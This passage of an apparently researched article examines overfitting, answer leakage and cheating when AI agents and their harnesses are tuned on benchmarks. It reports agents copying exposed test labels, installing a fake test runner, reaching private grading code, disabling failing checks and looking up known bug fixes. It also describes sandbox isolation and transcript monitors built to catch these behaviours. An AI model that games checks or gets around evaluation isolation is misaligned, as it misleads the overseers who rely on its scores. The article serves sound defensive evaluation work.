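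The last column is a fairer comparison because both methods get credit for any success in five attempts. Harness evolution solved 79.0% of the tasks, and sampling with the unchanged harness solved 82.0%. Nearly all of that difference comes from GPT-5.4 mini. The two larger models averaged 86.3% with harness evolution and 86.0% with sampling, so rewriting the harness between attempts gained them almost nothing.

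Users could also apply repeated sampling without tests in practice. It gained 4.1 points, but it requires five attempts at every future task. A tuned harness needs only one attempt per task once the search is over, so a gain of even two points might justify the search over thousands of tasks. Matching the budget on 89 tasks doesn't account for this later saving. The saving depends on the gain carrying over to new tasks, which requires a different test.

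The finished harness may also use more computation on each task, for instance by sampling several answers and taking a vote. *Harness-Delta Attribution* controls for this by giving the original harness the same amount of computation per task. On CREATE, which tests how many good and varied associations a model can produce, the extra computation alone reproduced 49% of Meta-Harness's gain with Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 21 settings with significant gains, covering three search methods, extra computation accounted for an average of 14% of the gain, and detected shortcuts accounted for an average of 54%. Extra computation probably explains little of the gain from the Terminal-Bench harness that Lee and colleagues found, because that harness's main addition saves turns.

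### What the 34 held-out tasks can show

Wang and colleagues did test for transfer, in the experiment described earlier that split the tasks 45/10/34. The average stayed at 63.2%, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 unchanged and GPT-5.4 mini losing 1.4. The researchers conclude that the search had found task-specific shortcuts and was prone to severe overfitting.

The evidence for that is weak because there was little gain to carry over. When the search and the score used the same 89 tasks, harness evolution raised pass@1 from 67.6% to 69.7%, or about two tasks. Two measurements of GPT-5.4 mini with the original harness, each averaging two runs, differed by 2.5 points. A true gain of two points could have carried over in full without showing up on 34 tasks.

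A repeat with ten attempts instead of five gives somewhat better support. With Opus, the same-task score rose from 68.5% to 73.6%, while the held-out score fell from 63.3% to 63.0%. But this is only one model, and with 34 tasks, chance could still produce the difference between the two results.

The edits also don't look much like shortcuts. In the runs with a shared harness, the optimiser mostly added general advice, such as copying fragile files before changing them, and reminders to deliver something before time ran out. The edits in harness scaling were far more specific. One specified the exact version of a program to install, and another added facts about the dataset. But each of those harnesses served only one task, and none was used in the held-out test.

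The study is also not a replication of Meta-Harness. Wang and colleagues used another search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, and turned off the part that looks for existing harnesses elsewhere. They began with a minimal harness, whereas Lee and colleagues began with two strong ones. In the *VERSE* experiments, Meta-Harness itself improved results on held-out bug fixes, though most of the gain disappeared on newer tasks.

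Wang and colleagues suggest that the result may also be flat because Terminal-Bench isn't very sensitive to the harness. A basic prompt and a command line are enough for most tasks that current models can solve, and the remaining failures may reflect the model's own limits. If so, the benchmark's 89 tasks are too few to measure a small improvement and unsuited to finding a large one. The study shows that this search was a poor use of five attempts on Terminal-Bench, but not that harness search in general only memorises tasks.

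### What happened when new tasks arrived

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, July 2026) followed tuned agents as the set of tasks grew. It compared three optimisers on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model. The optimisers were RELAI-VCL, Meta-Harness and GEPA, which rewrites the prompt after reading about failed runs. All three researchers work at RELAI, the company behind RELAI-VCL.

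Each optimiser first tuned the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added ten new tasks and tested the tuned agents on all 22. Finally, each optimiser tuned its agent again on the full set. Every agent had two attempts per task.

| Agent | 12 tuned tasks | All 22, before retuning | All 22, after retuning | New tasks alone, before retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% | 10 of 20 attempts |
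| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% | 7 of 20 |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% | 14 of 20 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% | 13 of 20 |

The last column comes from subtracting the successes on the 12 tuned tasks from those on all 22. The researchers report 65% for RELAI-VCL, which matches this calculation. The middle score, which they call transfer, mixes tuned tasks with new ones. RELAI-VCL leads Meta-Harness by 4.5 points on that score, but Meta-Harness did slightly better on the new tasks alone.

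The new tasks were harder for the untuned agent too, which explains at least part of GEPA's drop from 70.8% to 54.5%. GEPA had one fewer successful attempt than the untuned agent across all 22 tasks, and three fewer on the new tasks alone. These differences are too small to show that tuning did harm.

The text of the prompt is much stronger evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103, including lessons headed with the names of three of the 12 tasks. One lesson gives the exact folder where a web page has to be. After the second round, the prompt had 195 lines and lessons for five named tasks, and the score on all 22 tasks rose to 72.7%. By then GEPA had tuned on all 22, so we can't tell from that score whether the prompt would do any better on a third batch.

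In the first round, Meta-Harness made only general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished. These added one success on the tuned tasks and four on the new ones. In the second round, every candidate scored below the existing harness. The researchers kept one of them anyway, and the score fell from 68.2% to 59.1%. Keeping the existing harness would have avoided the loss, so part of the "stall" they describe comes from how they chose the final version.

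They credit RELAI-VCL's result to a rule that rejects any edit which breaks a task the agent could already solve. The rule is sensible and may well discourage narrow tricks, but its effect is unclear because RELAI-VCL could also edit more parts of the agent than GEPA could, and nobody ran it without the rule. RELAI-VCL also added steps that look for the benchmark's verifier and run checks before the agent finishes. These steps may help on other Terminal-Bench tasks but be useless in work that has no verifier.

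### Games that the agent has to learn

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on games. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar visual game without telling it the rules or the goal, and gives higher scores for finishing levels in fewer moves. The researchers let agents build a separate harness for each of the 25 public games while playing, with up to 2,000 actions per game. They chose models that did not already score close to perfect.

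With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score was 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when the agent could write its own notes, skills and tools. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Opus scored 59.3 when it could write only notes, so notes account for part of its gain. The agents also wrote small programs, for example to compare two screens, and used each about ten times per game. Opus scored higher with the full set of changes in 19 games and lower in four, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

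The gains were smaller in five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where each agent had 12 hours. Opus rose from 48.3 to 54.7, and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. These figures use the best score the agent reached at any time, for both the fixed and the changing harness.

Showing that an agent learned to play a particular game well doesn't require a held-out test. Adapting to the game is the ability being tested, and anyone who lets an agent play the game gets the same feedback from it. Testing whether the tools written for one game make the agent better at games in general would require new games.

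### When a same-task score is a fair report

A score on the tasks used for tuning is fair to report when those tasks are the whole job and the checker will be available when someone does the job. For example, a company might want a faster version of one program, or fixes for a fixed list of bugs, each with a reliable test. It can search as much as it likes, because the product is the set of solutions. Readers still need to know how many attempts the search used, including those in earlier searches, and what repeated sampling achieved with the same number of attempts. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the repeated-sampling result would have changed the choice of method.

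A leaderboard score such as Meta-Harness's 76.4% is a fair measure of what an automatic search could achieve on a public contest, provided that it is labelled that way. The score reflects both the harness and the effort that went into fitting it to 89 known tasks. It would be misleading to compare it with the score of an agent that nobody tuned on Terminal-Bench, or to use it to decide whether an agent is capable or safe enough to release.

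Before claiming a better agent, a developer has to freeze the tuned harness and run it alongside the original on tasks that weren't used to develop either one. The ten candidates in the Terminal-Bench search cost about $70 each, so comparing two harnesses on a similar number of new tasks might cost around $140, much less than another search. Finding enough suitable tasks is harder, because a two-point gain would be too small to detect on another 89.

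## Keeping the checker out of the feedback loop

A held-out test is useful only if neither the optimiser nor the people running it see the results until tuning is finished. A disclosure rule sets out what the optimiser may see from each group of tasks. It may see everything from the search set, including answers and full execution traces, because nobody will report that score. From the selection set it sees one overall score per candidate, which is enough to choose between them. It sees nothing from the held-out test until it has named a single final candidate. If it could name ten and keep the best result, the test would be another selection set. The reusable holdout described earlier is a mathematical form of the same idea, but it needs far more tasks than most agent benchmarks have.

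### HarnessOpt-Bench as a worked design

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, describe a complete system that follows this rule. They work at the data company Scale AI, and their benchmark measures how well AI models can improve a harness. The optimiser is a language model working through a coding tool such as Claude Code. It starts from a deliberately simple harness, the seed, and can rewrite nearly all of its code. It can't change the model inside the harness, the environment in which the tasks run, or the checker. A search goes as follows:

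1. The server creates a pool of candidates that contains only the seed.
2. The optimiser can edit a harness and save the new version to the pool.
3. Or it can spend some of its budget on a test, by choosing a harness from the pool and a set of development or validation tasks.
4. The server runs the harness on those tasks, which produces an average score as well as a result and a trace for each task.
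5. The server passes on only what the disclosure rule allows for that group of tasks.
6. The optimiser repeats steps 2 to 5 until it is ready to stop or its budget runs out. It then names one harness from the pool.
7. The server runs that harness three times on each test task and reports how much it improved on the seed.

Because the seed stays in the pool, an optimiser that has found nothing better can hand it back unchanged, and several did.

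| Group of tasks | Share of the benchmark | What the optimiser sees | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development (the search set) | 20% | The tasks, the result for each one, and full traces | Four full passes |
| Validation (the selection set) | 40% | One average score per request | Four full passes |
| Test | 40% | Nothing | One final candidate |

The suite applies this frozen split to four existing benchmarks. It splits OfficeQA, the set of questions about Treasury documents, into 49 development, 98 validation and 99 test tasks.

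The number of requests is also capped, though the paper gives the cap as 100 per group in one place and 200 in another. The usage figures fit 200, because the median optimiser's 8 requests were 4% of the cap. The limit on passes was much tighter, and the median optimiser used 82% of it.

These limits matter most for the validation tasks. If each task is scored as a pass or a fail, the averages from four full runs over OfficeQA's 98 validation tasks carry at most about 27 bits. But the protocol as written lets the optimiser choose which validation tasks to run, so it can run one at a time and learn each task's result. With 200 requests, it could do this twice for every validation task. The median of 8 requests suggests that this wasn't common, but a server can rule it out by always scoring the whole validation set.

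The optimisers rarely used the traces. They requested detailed parts of a trace only 16 times, in 7 of the 111 scored runs, and mostly used the result for each task. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that full traces greatly helped Meta-Harness. The two studies used different tasks and search methods, so it's hard to say how much traces help in general.

An optimiser could ignore all these rules if they were only instructions in its prompt. Ursekar and colleagues therefore run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that doesn't contain the test tasks, the passwords for the AI models or the code that enforces the budget. A separate evaluation server controls all three. The optimiser can read its results but can't alter them, and each harness runs in its own fresh sandbox. Every call to a model goes through a gateway that checks the model against an approved list and counts the tokens.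 The system also saves every candidate permanently, so an auditor can later see what changed and when.

This protection covers only a single search. If a developer reads the test score, adjusts the optimiser's instructions and starts a second search, the test tasks have influenced that search even though the optimiser never saw them. A disclosure rule should therefore cover the people involved as well as the software.

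### Normalised gain and the noise band

Four benchmarks with different starting scores are hard to compare in raw points. Ursekar and colleagues report normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

gain = (final score − seed score) / (1 − seed score).

On OfficeQA the seed scored 34.1%, which left 65.9 points to gain. The best optimiser, Claude Opus 5, achieved an average gain of 0.63, or 0.63 × 65.9 = 41.5 points, so its harnesses scored about 75.6% on the test tasks. A gain of 1 would mean a perfect score, and a negative gain means the final harness was worse than the seed.

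A large gain doesn't necessarily mean a good harness, because the seeds are weak. Mini-swe-agent, an off-the-shelf harness that nobody had tuned for the OfficeQA tasks, scored 73.4% on them with the same model. On Terminal-Bench, the best normalised gain was 0.29, a rise from 24.1% to about 46%, while another off-the-shelf harness, opencode, scored 60.7%. Normalised gain is a sensible way to compare optimisers that start from the same seed, but a developer who wants a better agent should also compare the result with the best existing harness.

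Scores also vary when the same harness runs again. To measure this, the researchers scored the same candidate twice on the same tasks and used the median difference to set a noise band for each benchmark. On OfficeQA the band is 0.045, or about 3 points, and they treat any smaller difference as unresolved. This standard is quite lenient, because if the band is the median difference, two runs of an identical harness would differ by more than that about half the time. A band that covered 95% of such differences would be about three times as wide.

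The band also leaves out luck in the search itself, which can have a much larger effect. Two searches by the model Kimi K3, with the same coding tool and the same OfficeQA tasks, produced gains of 0.23 and 0.59.

In most searches, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so would harder test tasks, and Ursekar and colleagues say they can't tell which it was. Scoring the seed on both the validation and test tasks would help distinguish the two, because nobody selected the seed for its validation score.

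### Running the code in one place and judging it in another

Hiding the test tasks doesn't help if the agent's code can interfere with the checker. Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable because the checker usually has to run that code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent replaces a download tool with its own version. When the test program later calls the tool, it installs a fake test runner that reports success. Moving the tests to a clean container isn't enough if the verdict is still produced where the agent's code runs. In an earlier study cited in the paper, the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts after such a move and several rounds of hardening.

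Their system, SplitBench, divides each test into two parts. One of its tasks is to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which asks for every second letter, gives "ace". The original test runs this expression and checks the answer in the same program. SplitBench does it in three steps:

1. When the agent has stopped, SplitBench copies the files it changed into a fresh copy of the original environment. It copies only from the folders meant for the agent's work, so a fake download tool elsewhere stays behind.
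2. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code on the expression and returns whatever comes out. The answer "ace" isn't stored anywhere in this environment.
3. The checker, which runs outside that environment and holds the hidden answers, compares the output with "ace" and gives the verdict.

The agent's code can take over the whole test environment and print "all tests passed", but the checker looks only at the returned value. The environment has no network connection, and SplitBench destroys it after each case, so the code can't send the test inputs back to the agent. Everything except the hidden data and the random seed for generating test inputs can be public, including the checker's code.

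Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, which contains longer software projects. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 each. Many of the other 22 needed something SplitBench can't yet judge, such as a running server or a speed target. On 1,374 comparisons using the same files, SplitBench and the original checkers agreed 98.7% of the time. None of the 18 disagreements came from an error in SplitBench. In five, the original checker was wrong because it had counted crashed tests as passes.

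They then told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a pass on each task without solving it. In one round, it knew only the general design. In the other, it could also read the adapter and the checker's code, but not the hidden answers.

| Outcome | General design only | Adapter and checker code too |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original test was weak | 14 | 33 |
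| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the required behaviour | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

Most of the successful attacks therefore exploited tests that were too easy to satisfy. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in a file, so the attacker wrote a file containing every number below ten million. One of the conversion mistakes was a comment in the checker's code that stated the correct chess move. This is the same kind of leak as in the earlier examples, where people's notes describing a task gave away its answer.

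The last line of the table is good evidence for the basic design, but the attempts didn't test the isolation mechanism itself, because the researchers had told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the underlying machine. While converting the tasks, the agents also wrote 429 attacks, of which the original checkers accepted 230. SplitBench necessarily accepted none, because a conversion counted as finished only when it rejected all its attacks. Although SplitBench checks newly requested features by value, 87 of the DeepSWE conversions still rely on the original test runner's report for tests of existing features.

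SplitBench gives the agent no feedback. If a developer passes SplitBench's verdicts to an optimiser and asks for another version, the process becomes ordinary repeated testing and also needs a disclosure rule.

### Telling agents not to use the labels

Telling an agent not to use the test answers would be much easier than isolating them, and *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that predicted a yes-or-no outcome from census records. They had 600 training examples and a public test of 200 examples, whose correct labels were in a file the agents could open. Another 200 examples stayed hidden. After each round, a simulated user told the agent its public score and asked for a better one. In all ten runs the agent eventually used the public labels, and the public score reached 100% while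 accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81%.

The main study, AgentPressureBench, uses 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly from Kaggle contests. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, making 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. A language model read the code from each round and found that agents had exploited the exposed evaluation labels in 403 runs, or 30%. The paper's conclusion gives the number of such runs as 462, but the rates for each family of models fit 403. Human reviewers agreed with the language model's judgement on 92% of a sample, and most of the model's errors were missed exploits.

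The agents mostly copied the labels into their predictions or trained on them. They did this on all 34 tasks, and stronger agents did it more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. GPT-5.4 did it in 97% of its runs. These models are no longer the newest, so current rates may differ. User pressure also increased use of the labels by round five, from a quarter of runs when the user politely asked for another improvement to three quarters when the user demanded a clear jump in the score.

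Chen and colleagues then tried adding an instruction, using four agents and three tasks.

| Added instruction | Runs that used the labels |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| The labels belong to a held-out test | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Do not use the labels for training, tuning or prediction | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |

An explicit ban is worth including, since it adds only one sentence to the prompt. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the labels, reread the ban and went back to ordinary work. The milder reminder was easier to get around. Claude Opus 4.6 decided that it shouldn't train on the labels, but copied them into its answers instead. Its public score was perfect, but its private score was 0.01 out of 1.

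The 8.3% is one run out of twelve, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. Even one in twelve would be too high for a developer who runs many searches and keeps the best, because the chance that at least one of ten runs used the labels would be 58%. That run would probably have the highest public score, so the developer would choose it. An agent can't copy labels that are on a server it can't reach, however much the user pressures it.

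Instructions are still useful where isolation can't help. An agent may need a website that also hosts a published solution, and a network filter that allows the whole site can't separate the solution from the pages the agent needs. Isolation also has to withstand agents that look for a way around it. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached private grading code, and according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a related attack that month seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked.

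### An isolated checker can still be wrong

Separating the checker from the agent doesn't make its verdicts correct, and can even introduce errors. Junjie Chen found this in an October 2026 study of the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The benchmark's checker compares the shop database the agent leaves behind with the one the correct actions would have produced. To create the correct version, the checker resets the database and performs those actions on it, but it never restores the agent's version.

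This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which uses the verdict and doesn't read the database again. Chen's software scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already contained the correct solution. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could therefore pass the database check.

Chen replayed the recorded actions from all 4,320 runs on clean databases, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Some of the four agents lost 24 points and others 34, so DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. A held-out test wouldn't have caught the error, because the same faulty checker would have scored the held-out tasks too.

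A few simple checks before tuning can catch faults in the checker. A run that does nothing should fail, and the official solution should pass. Calling the checker shouldn't change the database, and the order in which it scores the runs shouldn't affect the results. To test a set of eight such checks, Chen planted faults in three checkers, two of which shared the same code. The checks caught 54 of the 57 planted faults that measurably changed a checker's behaviour. The three they missed were the same fault in each checker, which made it hide its internal errors. Chen wrote all the faults, so the checks may do less well on unfamiliar ones. The method also didn't transfer to a second benchmark that Chen tried.

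### What hidden tests cost

Outsiders found the weak tests in Terminal-Bench and the side effect in TAU-bench because they could read the tasks and the checkers' code. If a benchmark is entirely hidden, only its owner can find such mistakes, and a developer who gets a surprisingly low score can't tell whether the checker was at fault. Publishing the checker's code and hiding only the answers, as SplitBench allows, partly solves this problem. An owner can also give an independent reviewer access to whatever stays hidden.

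Hiding tasks also leaves the optimiser less to learn from. In HarnessOpt-Bench, it gets detailed results on only a fifth of the tasks (17 for Terminal-Bench), so it can easily miss rare faults. Writing more tasks would help, but it takes skilled work, and the owner may have to keep doing it. Testing a commercial model also means sending the hidden tasks to its provider, which may keep a copy.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

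In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found no significant difference in saturation between public and private ones. This may seem to cast doubt on secrecy altogether. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level reached so far, that it can no longer separate them. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*. The saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

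The index doesn't measure leakage. Five models that never saw the answers can score about the same because they have all learned the skill. Leakage can also make a benchmark look less saturated by lifting one model well above the others. To find out whether secrecy prevents leakage, researchers would have to compare the same models on exposed tasks and similar unexposed ones, which this study didn't do.

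The comparison is also weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Akhtar and colleagues counted eight private benchmarks in an earlier copy of the paper and reached the same conclusion, so deciding which benchmarks are private isn't simple. The study also compares benchmarks at a single point in time, so it doesn't directly show how fast either kind saturates.

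The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions in the usual formula with its square root, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. A test with 500 questions then counts as if it had about 22. MATH-500, where the top five models are within one point of each other, gets an index of 0.92, but the usual formula would give about 0.14, which the researchers would class as low. The choice of formula matters less for comparing public and private benchmarks, because both formulas rank the 60 benchmarks in a similar order.

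Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually fit their models to any fixed test, though they say their data can't establish the cause. This could happen on a private benchmark too. Hiding the answers prevents copying, but developers who see their scores can still keep the changes that raise them.

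The researchers also recommend replacing tasks regularly and rotating hidden subsets. This makes leaked answers less useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can tell the best models apart. LiveBench's makers regularly update it to limit contamination, but it had a saturation index of 0.99, with the leading models all scoring around 79%.

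## Checking a tuned system for leakage

Isolation can fail unnoticed, and many developers tune without it. An audit checks for leakage after tuning. The table lists five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search prompts, memory and code for task names and answers | Copied answers and special cases for named tasks | Paraphrases, and general-looking rules that happen to suit the benchmark | An ordinary phrase that matches a search term |
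| Read logs for contact with grading files or published solutions | Answers the agent found while working | Anything the developer or the model already knew | An attempt to cheat that failed |
| Compare the gain on tuned tasks with the gain on other tasks | Fitting to particular tasks, by any route | Shortcuts that work on every task | Chance, or one group having little room to improve |
| Run tasks written after tuning ended | Memorised tasks, and held-out tasks that leaked | Shortcuts that also work on the new tasks | New tasks that are harder for every system |
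| Change the test procedure but keep the tasks | Reliance on file names, layout or order | Memorised answers, and any change nobody tried | A sensible harness that breaks when a field gets a new name |

### Searching the text

A text search takes minutes, and it should cover every file the optimiser could write to. Lee and colleagues ran one on the harnesses that Meta-Harness produced. Zhu and colleagues give more exact rules in *Bad Genius*, for their version of an optimiser called HarnessCompass. On OfficeQA, the questions about Treasury documents, their program rejects a harness that shares any run of eight tokens with a question from the tuning data. It also rejects one that names a file containing an answer, or that pairs a year from a question with a long number from its answer. Long numbers make good search terms because they rarely match by accident, whereas an answer like "yes" often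 does.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, show how many false alarms a broader search can raise. Their benchmark tests how well AI models build agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. The model interviews a simulated customer, builds an agent and submits it for scoring on held-out cases. Before any scored run, each task has to pass four gates:

1. A program searches for leaks, and a person reads the trace of a run.
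2. The developers close every leak found at the first gate.
3. They make sure that the model doesn't recognise the benchmark a task came from.
4. They make sure that no file supplied in advance gives away requirements the model should learn by asking the customer.

The program looks for marker strings in everything the model could see, including its files and the text of every model call. Srivastava and colleagues deliberately set it to flag too much. It raised 348 hits across seven tasks, and a person who read them in context found no real leaks. For example, it flagged the phrase "ground truth" where models had used it for test cases they made up themselves.

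A count of hits is therefore not evidence of leakage. Someone has to read them, but at a minute each, 348 hits would take only about six hours. More specific search terms, such as the actual answers, would produce fewer false alarms.

It is also unclear whether the search missed any leaks, because the paper reports no test with planted ones. There was plausibly nothing to find, since the evaluation cases were never in the container where the model worked, and the evaluation environment started only after that container had stopped. An auditor can test a search like this by planting one exact answer and one paraphrase, like those in the Infineon benchmark, and checking whether the search finds them.

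The OfficeQA harness that passed all of Zhu and colleagues' string rules still scored lower than the untuned one on 76 sealed questions (64.0% against 68.0%).

### Reading the logs

An audit should cover the logs of both the agent and the optimiser. A simple start is to list every file they opened and every web address they requested, and compare the list with the locations of the tests, answers and saved results. This can miss an answer in an unexpected place. For example, CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution string accidentally left in a configuration file.

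To catch such cases, someone has to read the transcripts of what the agents did, and there are usually far too many for people to read unaided. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from recent tests, each dozens of pages long. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. The two transcripts mentioned earlier, in which o3 looked up bug fixes, were among 498, so reading 50 at random would have had only about a 19% chance of finding at least one of them.

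CAISI therefore recommends using AI tools to help read transcripts. It also advises evaluators to review transcripts when they test a new model, not only when they adopt a new benchmark, because a new model may find new ways to cheat. CAISI's own tool (CAISI, 2025) gives three AI models the transcript, some background on the task and examples of cheating to look for. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its rating and points to the relevant messages. The tool reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating, though CAISI says the tool may still have missed some.

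Failed attempts to cheat often cause false alarms. All 14 models in one of CAISI's analyses tried to guess a Cybench solution string on at least one task, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in bug-fixing tasks, but the scoring system restored the original tests before using them. These attempts didn't raise any scores, though they may matter for other reasons.

Other cases involve no contact with grading files. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five bug-fixing tasks without a proper fix, for instance by disabling a failing check. Under the definition on CAISI's *Background* page, this is cheating because it defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that.

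Evaluators can use logs to count how often an agent found an answer. To measure how much this raised its score, they can close the leak and rerun the test. Jain did this in 2026 for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, and reported the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs, and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Jain then removed the code's history and blocked nearly all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

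Blocking the internet lowered Opus 4.8's score by 14 points. The score would have fallen by about 55 points if the model had been unable to fix any of those bugs without looking up the answer, so it could apparently have solved around three quarters of them itself. The leak may account for less than 14 points, because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help such as documentation.

### Comparing each group before and after tuning

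The held-out gap can reveal fitting to particular tasks even when nobody knows how the information reached the system. But a gap also appears if the tuned tasks were already easier, so the untuned system has to be run on both groups too. Zhu and colleagues report the figures needed for this comparison on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. They used Meta-Harness to tune a harness on 30 questions and tested it on 45 sealed ones.

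| Questions | Untuned harness | Tuned harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 used for tuning | 81.1% | 84.4% | +3.3 points |
| 45 sealed | 76.9% | 67.1% | −9.8 points |
| Gap | 4.2 points | 17.3 points | 13.1 points |

The tuned harness has a held-out gap of 17.3 points. The untuned harness already scored 4.2 points higher on the tuning questions than on the held-out ones, so that part of the gap did not come from tuning, and subtracting it leaves 13.1 points. The changes in score give the same figure. After tuning, the score rose 3.3 points on the tuning questions and fell 9.8 points on the held-out ones, and 3.3 − (−9.8) = 13.1.

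Zhu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 2.7 to 16.9 points for the drop on the sealed questions, which implies a standard error of about 3.6. They give no interval for the 30 tuning questions, but if results vary as much among those as among the sealed questions, the standard error is about 4.4. The combined standard error is √(3.6² + 4.4²), or 5.7 points, so the 95% interval for the 13.1-point difference is about 2 to 24. Tuning therefore probably did affect the two groups differently, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

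The comparison doesn't show why the groups differ. The score on the tuning questions rose by only three correct answers in 90 attempts, which could easily result from choosing the best of nine candidates. Most of the 13.1-point gap comes from the drop on the sealed questions. The tuned harness was probably worse than the original, but its score on the tuning questions didn't show this.

Both the tuned and untuned harnesses need fresh runs on both groups of tasks. Suppose a developer chose the tuning tasks because the untuned system had failed them. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the score on these tasks would probably rise on a rerun even without tuning. The comparison is also misleading if the untuned system already solves nearly all of one group, because that group's score can then rise only slightly.

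Srivastava and colleagues made a similar comparison when models wrote their own tests and used them to improve the agents they were building. Over 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the model's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the held-out score rose by 3.2. When both scores changed in a round of improvement, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. The model's own tests were a decent guide to whether a change helped, but they greatly overstated how much. Some of the gap arose because these tests were small and often too easy, rather than from overfitting.

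### Running newer tasks

Comparing tasks used in tuning with other tasks works only if the others stayed out of tuning. Tasks written after tuning ended can't have leaked into it, and if they are also newer than the model, the model can't have memorised them. The *VERSE* experiments used newer tasks in this way and showed that the untuned system has to run on them too.

If nobody can write new tasks, a separate collection that played no part in tuning is a reasonable substitute. Zhu and colleagues used OfficeQA Pro V2, which has 90 questions on different documents. The untuned harness scored 68.0% on the sealed questions from the original collection but only 27.0% on Pro V2, so a low score there is not by itself evidence about the effect of tuning. HarnessEvolve, an optimiser that already uses held-out tasks to choose among its edits, produced a harness that scored 1.3 points above the untuned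 one on the original collection and 3.0 points below it on Pro V2. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but this harness hasn't shown a gain that carries over to the new collection.

### Changing the test but keeping the tasks

A before-and-after comparison can't reveal a shortcut that works on every task, such as the advice mentioned earlier to look for units just above a table. A held-out split changes the tasks but keeps their shared file formats, naming rules and search tools, so Zhu and colleagues kept the tasks and changed these shared features instead.

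They distinguish a shortcut from information that the task really requires. In a multiple-choice test, writing the answer in the format that the checker expects is a legitimate adaptation. Preferring option C because the right answer is often there is a shortcut, and shuffling the options would expose it. Their method, CHASE, looks for changes of this kind automatically:

1. An AI agent improves the harness.
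2. Another agent, the Challenger, studies the new harness and proposes changes to the test format that might remove its gain.
3. A program rejects any change that affects the questions, answers, available information, tools, limits or scoring.
4. The original and improved harnesses both run with and without the most damaging change, on fresh questions.
5. If the gain shrinks by more than a set amount, later versions of the harness must keep most of their gain under that change too.

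Running the original harness matters because a new format may make the questions harder for every system.

In the first round on OfficeQA, the improved harness added an instruction to keep track of units and broadened the searches. The Challenger proposed moving each table's units and notes in front of the table, in case the harness depended on their usual position. The change that ran was simpler and only renamed the field containing each search result's text and added a label saying "before", leaving the text itself unchanged.

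On the 49 tuning questions, with two attempts at each, the harness went from eight more correct answers than the original harness (a gain of 8.2 points) to five fewer (a loss of 5.1 points). On 24 fresh questions with five attempts at each, the change lowered the harness's score relative to the original by 14 points.

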